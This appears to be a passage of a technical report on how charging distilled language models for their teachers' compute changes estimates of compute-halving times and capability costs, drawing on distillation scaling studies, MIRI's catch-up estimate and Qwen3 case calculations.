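For example, a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of about 2.24 after ordinary training on 100 billion tokens, according to the published constants. The table gives its loss after distillation on the same number of tokens.

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.31 |
| 2.2 | 2.25 |
| 2.0 | 2.20 |
| 1.8 | 2.21 |
| 1.5 | 2.28 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because the equation for ordinary training predicts a loss of about 1.9 for even the largest models in the study. With the best teacher in the table, the student reaches a loss of 2.20. Matching that without a teacher would take about 1.9 times as many tokens, and so about 1.9 times the student's own compute. A 1% error in the student's loss could put that multiple anywhere between about 1.2 and 3.

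Running the teacher can easily use up this saving. By the earlier formula for forward passes, a teacher more than 2.7 times as large as the student would do so even if none of its training compute were charged to the student.

### Results under each way of counting

Busbridge and colleagues used the two laws to find the best plan for each of their four accounting scenarios and compared it with ordinary training at the same total compute.

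| Compute counted | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Student's training only | Distillation wins up to a budget that grows with the student's size; beyond that, ordinary training does as well |
| Student's training and running the teacher | The same pattern, with a smaller advantage for distillation |
| Student's training and the teacher's training | Ordinary training wins, although the difference fades at very large budgets |
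| All three | Ordinary training wins, again with little difference at very large budgets |

They consider the result for a single student unsurprising, because otherwise training a model indirectly through a teacher would beat training it directly on the data, even after counting the teacher's training compute. The result doesn't rule out compute savings for a family of students, which depend on the break-even number discussed earlier.

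The paper's estimates of the saving are modest. Distilling a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 takes about three quarters of the compute that ordinary training would take, and distilling one with 10 billion parameters to a loss of 2.2 takes about half. Training without a teacher therefore takes about 1.3 times as much compute as distillation in the first case and twice as much in the second. The paper assigns these figures to the scenario that counts all the compute, but it also reports that ordinary training is always more efficient in that scenario. The scenario is probably mislabeled, and the figures probably leave out the teacher's training.

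The saving disappears as a student approaches the best loss possible for its size. In the example above, ordinary training could never bring the 1-billion-parameter model's loss below about 2.08, and distillation doesn't lower that limit. Busbridge and colleagues compared the limits implied by their two laws for models of 100 million to 100 billion parameters and found that they agreed, as long as the student had the best possible teacher. With any other teacher, the student stops at a higher loss than ordinary training would eventually reach.

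By this measure, a teacher helps a small model reach a given level sooner but doesn't raise the highest level it can reach. With enough compute, the small model could always reach the same level alone, so it is easy to defend charging the student for only a small share of the teacher's training compute.

This finding conflicts with earlier work on image recognition, in which distillation worked best when students trained for a very long time. Busbridge and colleagues are not sure why, but they note that the image models were trained on a small set of examples many times, while their own models were trained on little repeated text. A teacher may help a developer who is short of data more than one who is short of compute.

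### The capacity gap

In the table above, the student's loss falls and then rises as the teacher improves. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and Busbridge and colleagues also observed it in their experiments. As the teachers improved, the students' probabilities matched the teachers' less and less closely, until the students could no longer benefit from a better teacher.

A simplified mathematical model may explain why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Teacher and student each approximate a target by adding up simple functions, and the total weight each can give those functions is limited. A teacher with more functions than the student spreads its weight over some that the student doesn't have, which leaves less for those the student could copy. As the teacher gains functions, the student's error falls until both have the same number, then stops falling and eventually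 rises. In experiments with small neural networks, a teacher of fixed size could also become too strong for its student by training on more data.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found the same pattern on benchmarks. They trained 24 teachers of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, and distilled each into a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks was 4.3% higher than after ordinary training. The gain fell to 2.8% when the same teacher was trained on 300 billion tokens.

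The gap also appears when the student learns to reason. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, taught mathematics to models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family by having a teacher evaluate the student's own answers. Their smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored up to 40.8% with a teacher of 3 billion parameters, 39.0% with one of 7 billion and 37.7% with one of 14 billion.

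This is awkward for any rule that charges students for their teacher's training. Lu and Liu's longer-trained teacher took ten times as much compute as the shorter-trained one, so under a full charge its student would be charged ten times as much for the teacher, even though that student gained less. A large charge shows that the teacher took a lot of compute to train, which is weak evidence that the student needed all of it.

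### Comparing totals in a 2026 study

Lu and Liu trained students with and without a teacher on equal numbers of tokens, a comparison that leaves out all the teacher's compute. But they also trained models of the student's size for longer without a teacher, so their figures allow a rough estimate of the compute such a model would need to match a distilled student.

Ordinary training on 50 billion tokens gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model an average benchmark score of 40.1%. The largest gain from distillation, a relative 4.3%, would raise that to about 41.8%. Ordinary training on 80 billion tokens, 1.6 times as many, gave a model of the same size 41.9%. Matching distillation's largest gain in predicting text like the training data would also take less than 1.6 times the tokens, and matching its largest gain on other kinds of text would take between 1.6 and 2 times. These figures are approximate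 because Lu and Liu averaged percentage gains over several tests, but they agree well with the estimates from Apple's experiments.

Counting the teacher's compute reverses the advantage. One of the useful teachers that needed the least compute had 0.7 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. Training it took about 25% as much compute as training the student, and running it took another 14%. The student's score rose by 1.3%, to about 40.6%. An ordinary run without a teacher could use the same total compute to train on 69 billion tokens and, judging by the scores at 50 and 80 billion, would reach about 41%. By the same calculation, none of the 24 teachers saved compute on the benchmarks if it had only one student.

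The 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens and a teacher of the student's own size trained on 300 billion tokens tied for the largest benchmark gain. The same-size teacher scored 43.2%, higher than the student, and was itself trained without a teacher.

Lu and Liu also used a teacher that had the same size and training length as the student and differed only in its random starting point. Distilling from this teacher still raised the student's accuracy by 1.5%. Some of the benefit of distillation therefore doesn't depend on having a teacher that is more accurate than the student could have become alone.

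Lu and Liu usually got better results by mixing the teacher's signal with ordinary training, whereas Busbridge and colleagues found the teacher's signal alone about as good as the best mixture. Lu and Liu also found that a teacher's loss predicts the student's performance on text like its training data, but not on other text or on benchmarks.

### Reasoning tests

Apple's experiments provide little evidence about reasoning. Most of the models scored close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Their students also learned only from full lists of probabilities, while the best-known small reasoning models learned from text that a teacher wrote. The researchers expect their broader findings to apply to that method but didn't test it.

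DeepSeek compared training a small reasoning model with and without a teacher. It trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, and another copy on text generated by R1. The scores, in percent, come from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
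| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. Even R1's 7-billion-parameter student, at 55.5%, beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. The difference on MATH-500 is small, but both scores are near the maximum, which leaves little room for a larger one.

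This is much better evidence that students need teachers than anything in the studies of web text, but it doesn't show how much compute a small model would need to do as well without one. DeepSeek did not match the compute of the two runs or continue the reinforcement learning until the scores were equal. More than 10,000 steps of this particular training were not enough to equal the distilled model's scores, though a longer or better run might have closed some of the gap.

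*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares three other models that developers trained from the same Qwen base with reinforcement learning, using between 8,000 and 57,000 problems. They scored 27.3%, 41.9% and 50.6% on AIME 2024, while the base model scored 16.8%. All three fell short of the 61.2% scored by a model distilled from only 920 of R1's answers. The range among the three shows how much a stand-alone estimate depends on the developer's skill and choice of method.

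Results for smaller models are less consistent. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved most of the tested base models more than distillation did when both methods used the same questions.

Bao and colleagues found almost no difference between distillation and direct reinforcement learning when teacher and student were the same size. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 14,800 mathematics problems, then used them to teach copies that had not had this training. At every size, the student's best score was within half a percentage point of the score from direct reinforcement learning. Larger teachers were not reliably better, and the 3-billion-parameter student did better with a teacher of its own size than with one of 7 billion.

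Bao and colleagues' result may differ from DeepSeek's because they used easier problems and much smaller teachers. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes finds a correct answer, which it can then learn to repeat. A small model may do that often enough on school mathematics but too rarely on competition problems, where a strong teacher can supply the missing solutions. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it, and Bao and colleagues ran each combination only once.

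Small models can develop some reasoning without a teacher. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released this model before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data could not include a reasoning model's solutions. After about 10,000 updates, it clearly outperformed GPT-4o and Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. A newer base model may already have learned from reasoning models' text on the web, so training it without a teacher may not rule out their influence.

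### Compute for distillation and reinforcement learning

The difference in compute between distillation and reinforcement learning depends on how the teacher is used to train the student. When the teacher evaluates the student's own answers, each update takes about as much compute as in reinforcement learning. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) counts two forward passes and one backward pass for each method. One of the forward passes goes through a reference copy of the model in reinforcement learning and through the teacher in distillation.

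With a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the pair used in the paper's timing test, the teacher's larger forward pass adds about a quarter to the compute for these three passes. However, a variant that combines distillation with reinforcement learning took less time per step than reinforcement learning alone, because the student learned to write shorter answers. Any saving in the student's training must therefore come from shorter answers or fewer updates. The comparison also leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher.

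Claims of much larger savings usually compare different kinds of training. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026), a Lenovo study, reports that making a distilled model with 8 billion parameters is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training its ordinary counterpart, Qwen3-8B. The study counts 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the distilled model, covering the teacher's generated text and the student's fine-tuning, and 1.73 × 10²⁴ FLOP for all of Qwen3-8B's pre-training. But the distilled model started from Qwen3-8B. If that pre-training is counted for both models, the distilled one took slightly more compute.

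Pre-training dominates DeepSeek's comparison in the same way. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took less than a thousandth as much compute as pre-training its base model. If reinforcement learning could match the student with a hundred times as much compute as the fine-tuning, the model's total training compute would rise by only about 6%. The teacher would then have cut the compute for the last stage a hundredfold but barely changed the total, so how much the student seems to have needed its teacher would depend on whether an analyst counts pre-training.

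If no amount of reinforcement learning could bring a small model up to the student's level without a teacher, the stand-alone cost would be infinite whichever stages the analyst counts. DeepSeek's developers lean towards thinking that some large model has to be trained first. They call distillation economical and effective, but write that further advances may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

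## How each rule changes compute-halving times

A halving time depends on how far the compute needed for a capability falls, regardless of the level it starts from. If one model reaches a benchmark score with compute C₀, and another reaches the same score t months later with compute C₁, then

halving time = t / log₂(C₀ / C₁)

The logarithm is the number of halvings. If the compute falls 256-fold in 24 months, for example, it halves eight times, and each halving takes 3.0 months.

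Charging for teachers multiplies each student's compute by some factor. If m₀ is the factor for the earlier model and m₁ the factor for the later one, then

halving time = t / [log₂(C₀ / C₁) − log₂(m₁ / m₀)]

When both factors are the same, the last term is zero, so the whole curve moves up and the halving time stays at 3.0 months. The halving time gets longer only if the factor grows over the series, either because later students are charged more or because distilled models enter late. For example, if only the later model had a teacher and the charge multiplies its compute by 8, the fall in compute shrinks to 32-fold, which is five halvings of 4.8 months each. If only the earlier model had a teacher, the same charge would shorten the halving time to 2.2 months.

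The table applies the four rules to this example, assuming that the later model is the hypothetical 7-billion-parameter student from earlier sections and the first model had no teacher.

| Charge | Factor | Remaining fall in compute | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 256-fold | 3.0 |
| Marginal, teacher already exists | 4.3 | 60-fold | 4.1 |
| Average, ten students with equal shares | 14.3 | 18-fold | 5.8 |
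| Full | 104.3 | 2.5-fold | 18.5 |

The same charge lengthens the halving time more over a short period, because compute has halved fewer times. If compute halves every 3 months, it falls 16-fold in a year. A charge that multiplies the later model's compute by eight would reduce that to a twofold fall, and the halving time would rise to 12 months.

Researchers usually fit a line through more than two models, so the halving time also depends on where the students fall in the series. If five models come out six months apart, each with a quarter of the compute of the one before, the fitted halving time is 3 months. It rises to 4.3 months if the teacher charge multiplies the last model's compute by eight, and to 5.5 months if it does the same to the last two. Charging only the middle model moves the line up without changing its slope, so the halving time stays at 3 months.

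Some methods fit the line only to models that set a new record for low compute. In the five-model example, an eightfold charge would cost the last model its record, because it would then have twice the compute of the fourth. The line through the other four models would still give a halving time of 3.0 months, even though the final six months brought no new record. An analyst who applies a charge therefore has to recalculate which models set records and check whether new records have stopped.

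### MIRI's estimate

MIRI's December 2025 post uses this record-based method for models released between 2023 and 2025. It takes training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. The main analysis includes only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely", which leaves 80 models with an index score of at least 5.

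The author set thresholds every five points on the index. Each threshold's series starts with the first model to reach it and adds later models that set a record. A line fitted to the series gives the yearly rate. The table shows the nine thresholds included in the average.

| Score | Period | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 | 7 | 16-fold | 3.0 |
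| 10 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 | 3 | 70-fold | 2.0 |
| 15 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 6 | 11-fold | 3.5 |
| 20 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 8 | 9-fold | 3.9 |
| 25 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 | 7 | 210-fold | 1.6 |
| 30 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 | 5 | 17-fold | 3.0 |
| 35 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 5 | 26-fold | 2.6 |
| 40 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 6 | 16-fold | 3.0 |
| 45 | Feb 2025–Sep 2025 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 0.8 |

Three higher thresholds had two records each, less than two months apart, and the author gave them no weight in the average. The author chose the other weights subjectively, giving more to thresholds with many records. The weighted average is a 57-fold fall each year, which the author rounds to 60, and the halving time is about 2 months. The median across all twelve thresholds is a 16-fold fall each year. The author converts this to a halving time of 2.9 months, although a 16-fold fall is exactly four halvings a year,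 or one every 3.0 months.

The average depends heavily on the threshold of 45. Without it, the same weights give a 25-fold fall in compute each year, or a halving time of 2.6 months. The author's overall estimate, which is more cautious than the title, is that catch-up progress is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold (halving times of 12 to 1.6 months).

These rates are far above the historical rate of about threefold a year. For the growth of distillation to account for the difference, the formula requires the charging factor on record-setting models to grow about 6-fold a year to bring the median down to the historical rate, and about 20-fold a year to bring the average down. Over two years, those are factors of roughly 32 and 400. An average charge is unlikely to reach even 32 unless the teacher has very few students. A full charge could reach 32, since the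 hypothetical student's factor is 104.

The method keeps only the models with the least compute, so a zero charge makes it more likely to keep students. Students may therefore make up a larger share of the records than of the whole sample. The published results don't separate students from other models, so the actual growth in the factor is unknown.

### Objections to the estimate

Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, raised the most detailed objections in the comments. He first argued that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the results. He said many people believe the developers of these models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When such a model is the first to reach a score, the next developer to reach it will seem to have made rapid progress.

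Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach the threshold of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less estimated compute. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. An inefficient first model exaggerates the fall in compute, as does an uncharged student at the end of the series.

When the author reran the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but he thought this was a significant change for one or two models to cause. He preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

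The estimates at some thresholds depend much more on single models than the overall result does. The threshold of 10 has only three records, and removing one model can change the yearly fall in compute from 70-fold to 1.2-fold or to about 10 million-fold. The threshold of 20 has eight records, and removing one model gives falls from 8-fold to 33-fold. Charging one student for its teacher's compute could change a series of three records just as much.

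Shah distrusted the method mainly because its results varied so widely. When the author kept only the "confident" compute estimates, the yearly fall ranged from 1.2-fold at one threshold to about 19,000-fold at another. The author agreed that nobody should rely on a particular number, but replied that even the lower results were mostly above threefold. That is a fair reply to anyone defending the historical rate, but it is less useful for judging whether a charge for teachers lengthens the halving time from 3 months to 4, because the method's own errors are larger than that difference.

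Errors in compute estimates are a particular problem when the lowest figure sets the trend. An early version of the analysis gave rates of around 200-fold a year because the database had wrong figures for a few models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. The author checked and corrected the most influential estimates by hand. Epoch AI also had no usable figure for OpenAI's o1, which might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Including it would then have made that line less steep.

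Two of Shah's objections are that later developers are more likely to train for the benchmarks and that benchmark questions have had longer to leak into training text. Either would make recent models look more capable than they are, so the compute needed for a given capability would seem to fall faster than it really does. The author accepted both as important limitations. They apply fairly strongly to students, since Epoch AI suspects that distilled models do best on the tests their developers had in mind.

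The author and Shah disagreed about reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The author asked why reasoning training shouldn't count as progress like any earlier improvement, such as a better architecture. Shah replied that catch-up progress is measured to see what developers spend for a given benefit. Training compute used to be a good guide to that spending, but with reasoning models some of it moves from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with 8.5 million for the older Qwen2.5-72B. The author thought running costs would usually be too small to matter for dangerous uses. Shah replied that they do matter for economically useful tasks at the edge of what models can do today.

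According to the post, some of the index scores, especially for older models, are estimates of unclear origin. Another reader thought the post should have discussed this problem more, because it affects the early part of the trend lines. Restricting the data to models from July 2024 onwards hardly changed the results, giving a median of 17-fold and a weighted average of 71-fold.

By the end of the exchange, Shah agreed that catch-up progress is much faster than threefold a year, though he expected the method to overstate the rate. Ho and colleagues had tried the same method as a check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found a median of about 10-fold a year.

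### The forecast for September 2026

The author and Shah both made checkable forecasts of how little compute a model would need to reach 65 on the Intelligence Index by 29 September 2026. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied fall | Halving time (months) |
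|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post's author | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold | 2.8 |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold | 3.3 |

The date has passed, but nobody can settle the forecast as written, because the index has changed. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced three of its tests with harder ones. The Decoder reported that the best score dropped from 73 on the previous version to 50 on the new one. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on 4 September 2026, calling it an interim update to keep up with the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 5.0.1, which includes none of the three tests dropped in January.

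Scores from different versions are not comparable, even for the same model. Artificial Analysis scores Qwen3.6 35B A3B, a small Alibaba model, at 32 on version 4.1.1 in *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash* and at 19 on version 4.3 in *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*. A newer score for "DeepSeek V3.2" doesn't solve the problem either, because that is a separate release, which according to Artificial Analysis came out on 1 December 2025.

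Small models improved a great deal during the year. In August, the software developer Willison (2026) blogged that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. An earlier version of that model scored 45 in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B*, probably on much the same version of the index. Qwen 3.8 27B therefore seems likely to be at least as capable as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

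However, its training compute may not have been low. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the Qwen3 models of 2025, training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, is a better candidate. Training one with 3 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens would take about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is inside both intervals but more than three times the central forecast. It is unclear whether such a model had reached the required level by the deadline.

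Because the deciding model hasn't been identified, we also can't tell whether a teacher made it possible. The most likely candidates come from a company that distilled most of its Qwen3 models, but it may have trained their successors differently.

A future forecast could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is designed to keep scores comparable when benchmarks change. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives the model a score of 144 on this index. Anyone with compute estimates for the models that later reached 144 could measure how much the compute needed for that score had fallen, although the forecasters agreed on a different test.

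### Two Qwen models under each rule

MIRI's post includes a smaller check on its main trend that is easier to recalculate. The author compared two Alibaba models released about 7.5 months apart, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The author estimated 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the older model and 7.8 × 10²³ for the newer one, an 11-fold fall. At the main trend's rate of 57-fold per year, that fall would take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend well.

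The newer model had a teacher. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of eight models. Two, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, went through four stages of post-training, including two of reinforcement learning. The other six were students: five dense models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B. The students trained first on text from teachers and then by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher evaluated answers the students had generated.

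The report identifies that teacher only as "Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B" and does not list which teacher was used for each student. Qwen3-30B-A3B may have been distilled from either or both, so the calculation has to cover all three cases.

All eight models trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion for the older family. With the usual formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens, pre-training took:

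| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 18 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 | 36 | 7.1 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 | 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 36 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |

The author's estimate implies 3.3 billion active parameters, which Alibaba rounds to 3 billion. The author also added 10% to both models' compute for post-training. Leaving that out for every model keeps the comparison consistent and doesn't change the ratio between the original two.

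A marginal charge makes almost no difference here. Both teachers are products in their own right, so the student is charged only for running them. Alibaba doesn't report how many tokens they processed, but even 100 billion would take less than 1% of the student's own compute. To double the student's total, Qwen3-235B-A22B would have had to process about 16 trillion tokens, nearly half as many as were used in the student's pre-training.

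The next table gives the halving time in months. For the average charges, it assumes that the same teacher or teachers taught all six students.

| Charge | Taught by Qwen3-235B-A22B | Taught by Qwen3-32B | Taught by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Marginal | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Average, by students' own compute | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Average, equal shares | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Full | 15 | 265 | No fall |

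If each teacher had taught only three of the students, charging each student an equal share of its teacher's training compute would give a compute-halving time of 4.3 months for a student of Qwen3-235B-A22B and 5.5 months for a student of Qwen3-32B. Counting the teachers' other uses would bring the average charge back towards 2.2.

Every average charge in the table still gives a shorter halving time than the usual estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of those estimates, at 6, 7.5 and 8 months. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rate, but dividing the teachers' compute among their students would not by itself bring this pair into line with the older estimates.

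Under the full charge, with Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher, the student's total is 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 70% of the older model's, and the halving time is 15 months. The drop in compute is so small that minor choices change the halving time by months. For example, adding 10% for post-training to the two original models but not to the teacher lowers it to 12 months. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the totals are nearly equal and the halving time is 22 years. With both teachers, the student's total is 1.6 times the older model's, so the compute needed seems to have risen.

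Also charging the student for its teacher's teacher would eliminate the remaining fall in compute. Alibaba used answers from QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, to prepare its larger Qwen3 models for reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B was presumably built on Qwen2.5-32B, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train. Adding that to the total for the student of Qwen3-235B-A22B gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Qwen2.5-72B took.

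The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to select training problems for its successors and to grade some of their answers during reinforcement learning. If an analyst charges a newer model in full for that help, its total includes all of the older model's compute plus its own. Comparing the two totals could then never show progress, however good the new methods were. A full charge is therefore useless for measuring a trend in which each generation of models helps to train the next.

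### How much the teachers contributed

The calculation so far assumes that the newer model needed its teacher to match the older one. The scores of the two base models, before any post-training, suggest that it may not have. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for both on 15 benchmarks, and the table shows a selection.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B base | Qwen3-30B-A3B base |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.1 | 81.4 |
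| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 58.1 | 61.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.9 | 43.9 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Average of all 15 | 70.2 | 69.5 |

The older model scored higher on ten of the 15, but usually by only a few points. So before distillation began, Alibaba had nearly matched it with an eleventh of the compute. Post-training distillation may explain little of the gain at this level of capability.

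The switch to a sparse architecture probably explains more. Qwen3-14B, a dense model trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, averages 68.7 on these benchmarks before post-training. The sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B scores slightly higher with less than a quarter of the compute. On this comparison, sparsity accounts for a factor of about 4.2 out of the 11, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for better data and other changes.

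Some of that better data came from Qwen2.5 models, which wrote trillions of tokens of the Qwen3 pre-training text, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. If learning from generated text counts as distillation, all eight Qwen3 models are students from the start of their training. A 72-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, a fifth of the pre-training compute for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Smaller models would use much less, and Alibaba doesn't say how many tokens each model wrote. All eight Qwen3 models also shared the generated text.

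The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* explains that Alibaba also generated some of the older model's pre-training data, using Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a mathematics model of the same size. A charge for generated text would therefore raise the compute counted for both models. Its effect on the halving time would depend on how much more the newer model relied on such text, and neither report gives enough detail to work that out.

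Post-training greatly improved Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the model scored 80.4% when it reasoned at length and 32.8% with reasoning switched off. The older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 18.9%, and the student's teachers scored 85.7% and 81.4% with reasoning. But a halving time is based on the compute needed to match the older model, and the student far exceeded that model in mathematics. The student may have needed Alibaba's teachers to gain that extra ability, but not to match the older model.

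The case for charging is stronger for a smaller student. In its Qwen3 release post, Alibaba claims that even Qwen3-4B can rival Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Qwen3-4B took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP to pre-train, a ninth of the older model's compute. Before post-training, it averages 60.7 on the 15 benchmarks, almost ten points below the older model. Post-training, which for this student was mostly distillation, had to close that gap. The student's compute-halving time is 2.4 months with a zero charge, 3.4 with an equal share of Qwen3-235B-A22B's compute and 16 with a full charge.

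Reinforcement learning might have closed the gap too. Alibaba tested it only on the 8-billion-parameter student, where distillation produced better scores with about a tenth of the processor-hours that reinforcement learning took. That test started from a model already trained on a teacher's text, so it doesn't measure what a student could do without a teacher.

### Recalculating the whole trend

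Repeating this exercise for all of MIRI's data would require a teacher's history for each of the 80 models, not just the current record-holders. When a charge removes a student's record, a model just behind it may take its place, and that model could also be a student.

For each student, the analyst would need the teacher's compute, the number of tokens the teacher processed and an estimate of how many other students or uses it had. Where a developer hasn't named the teacher, the analyst can give only a range. The analyst would then have to find the records again under each rule and refit every line. Some thresholds have only two or three records now and might be left with too few to fit a line.

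The effect of a charge on the halving time depends on the models at both the start and the end of a series. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because the data include few weaker models from before 2023. If GPT-4 had no teacher, any charge on later students would tend to lengthen the halving time at all four thresholds. The series for higher thresholds begin in July 2024 or later, when distillation was already common, so the effects of charges at the start and end could partly cancel.

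An analyst would have to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two rules' halving times directly. They could repeatedly draw random samples of the models, calculate the halving time under both rules for each sample and record the difference. Each rule's halving time has a wide margin of error, but the difference might be fairly precise because the rules share the same scores and most of the same compute figures.

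Epoch AI's February 2026 review of existing estimates of software progress found pre-training efficiency improving several times over each year. No published study seems to have compared compute-halving times under different charging rules. The nearest attempt is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which compares results with and without distilled models but charges students nothing when it includes them. MIRI's author has published the data and code, so only information about teachers is missing. A first attempt could set limits without most of that information by fitting the lines once with every student charged nothing and once with every known or suspected student removed.

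## How each rule changes the cost of a fixed capability

A teacher charge adds its full amount to the compute counted for training a student to a set score. The developer can also spread the charge over every token the student processes, so it adds less to the compute per token the more heavily people use the student.

The training curve falls faster in money than in compute because hardware gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that hardware costs for a given performance fall by 30% a year, a factor of about 1.4. In the last section's example, training compute under a zero charge fell 256-fold in two years, or 16-fold a year. The cost in money would fall 23-fold a year with a zero charge, 11-fold with a marginal charge, 6-fold with an average charge for ten students and 2.2-fold with a full charge. A teacher trained a year before its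 student would have cost about 1.4 times as much per operation, so charging what the developer actually paid would slow the fall a little more.

### Compute per token served

Running costs recur with every use, whereas a developer pays for training once. To put both on one scale, an analyst can divide the training compute by the number of tokens the student processes in its lifetime:

compute per token served = 2N + (student's training + teacher charge) / lifetime tokens

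The first term is the compute for one forward pass of a student with N parameters.

Suppose a student has 8 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. Running it takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, and training it took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its teacher took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and has six students, so each student's equal share is 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The teacher generated only a few billion tokens of text for the student, so the compute for running the teacher is too small to matter. The table shows what each item adds to the student's running compute.

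| Lifetime tokens | Student's own training | Average charge | Full charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 300% | 519% | 3,125% |
| 10¹⁴ | 30% | 52% | 313% |
| 10¹⁵ | 3% | 5.2% | 31% |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.3% | 0.52% | 3.1% |

The choice of rule matters a lot for a student that serves 10¹⁴ tokens, but at 10¹⁶ tokens even the full charge adds only about 3%. The average charge equals the running compute at about 5 × 10¹³ tokens, or a year of serving 140 billion tokens a day.

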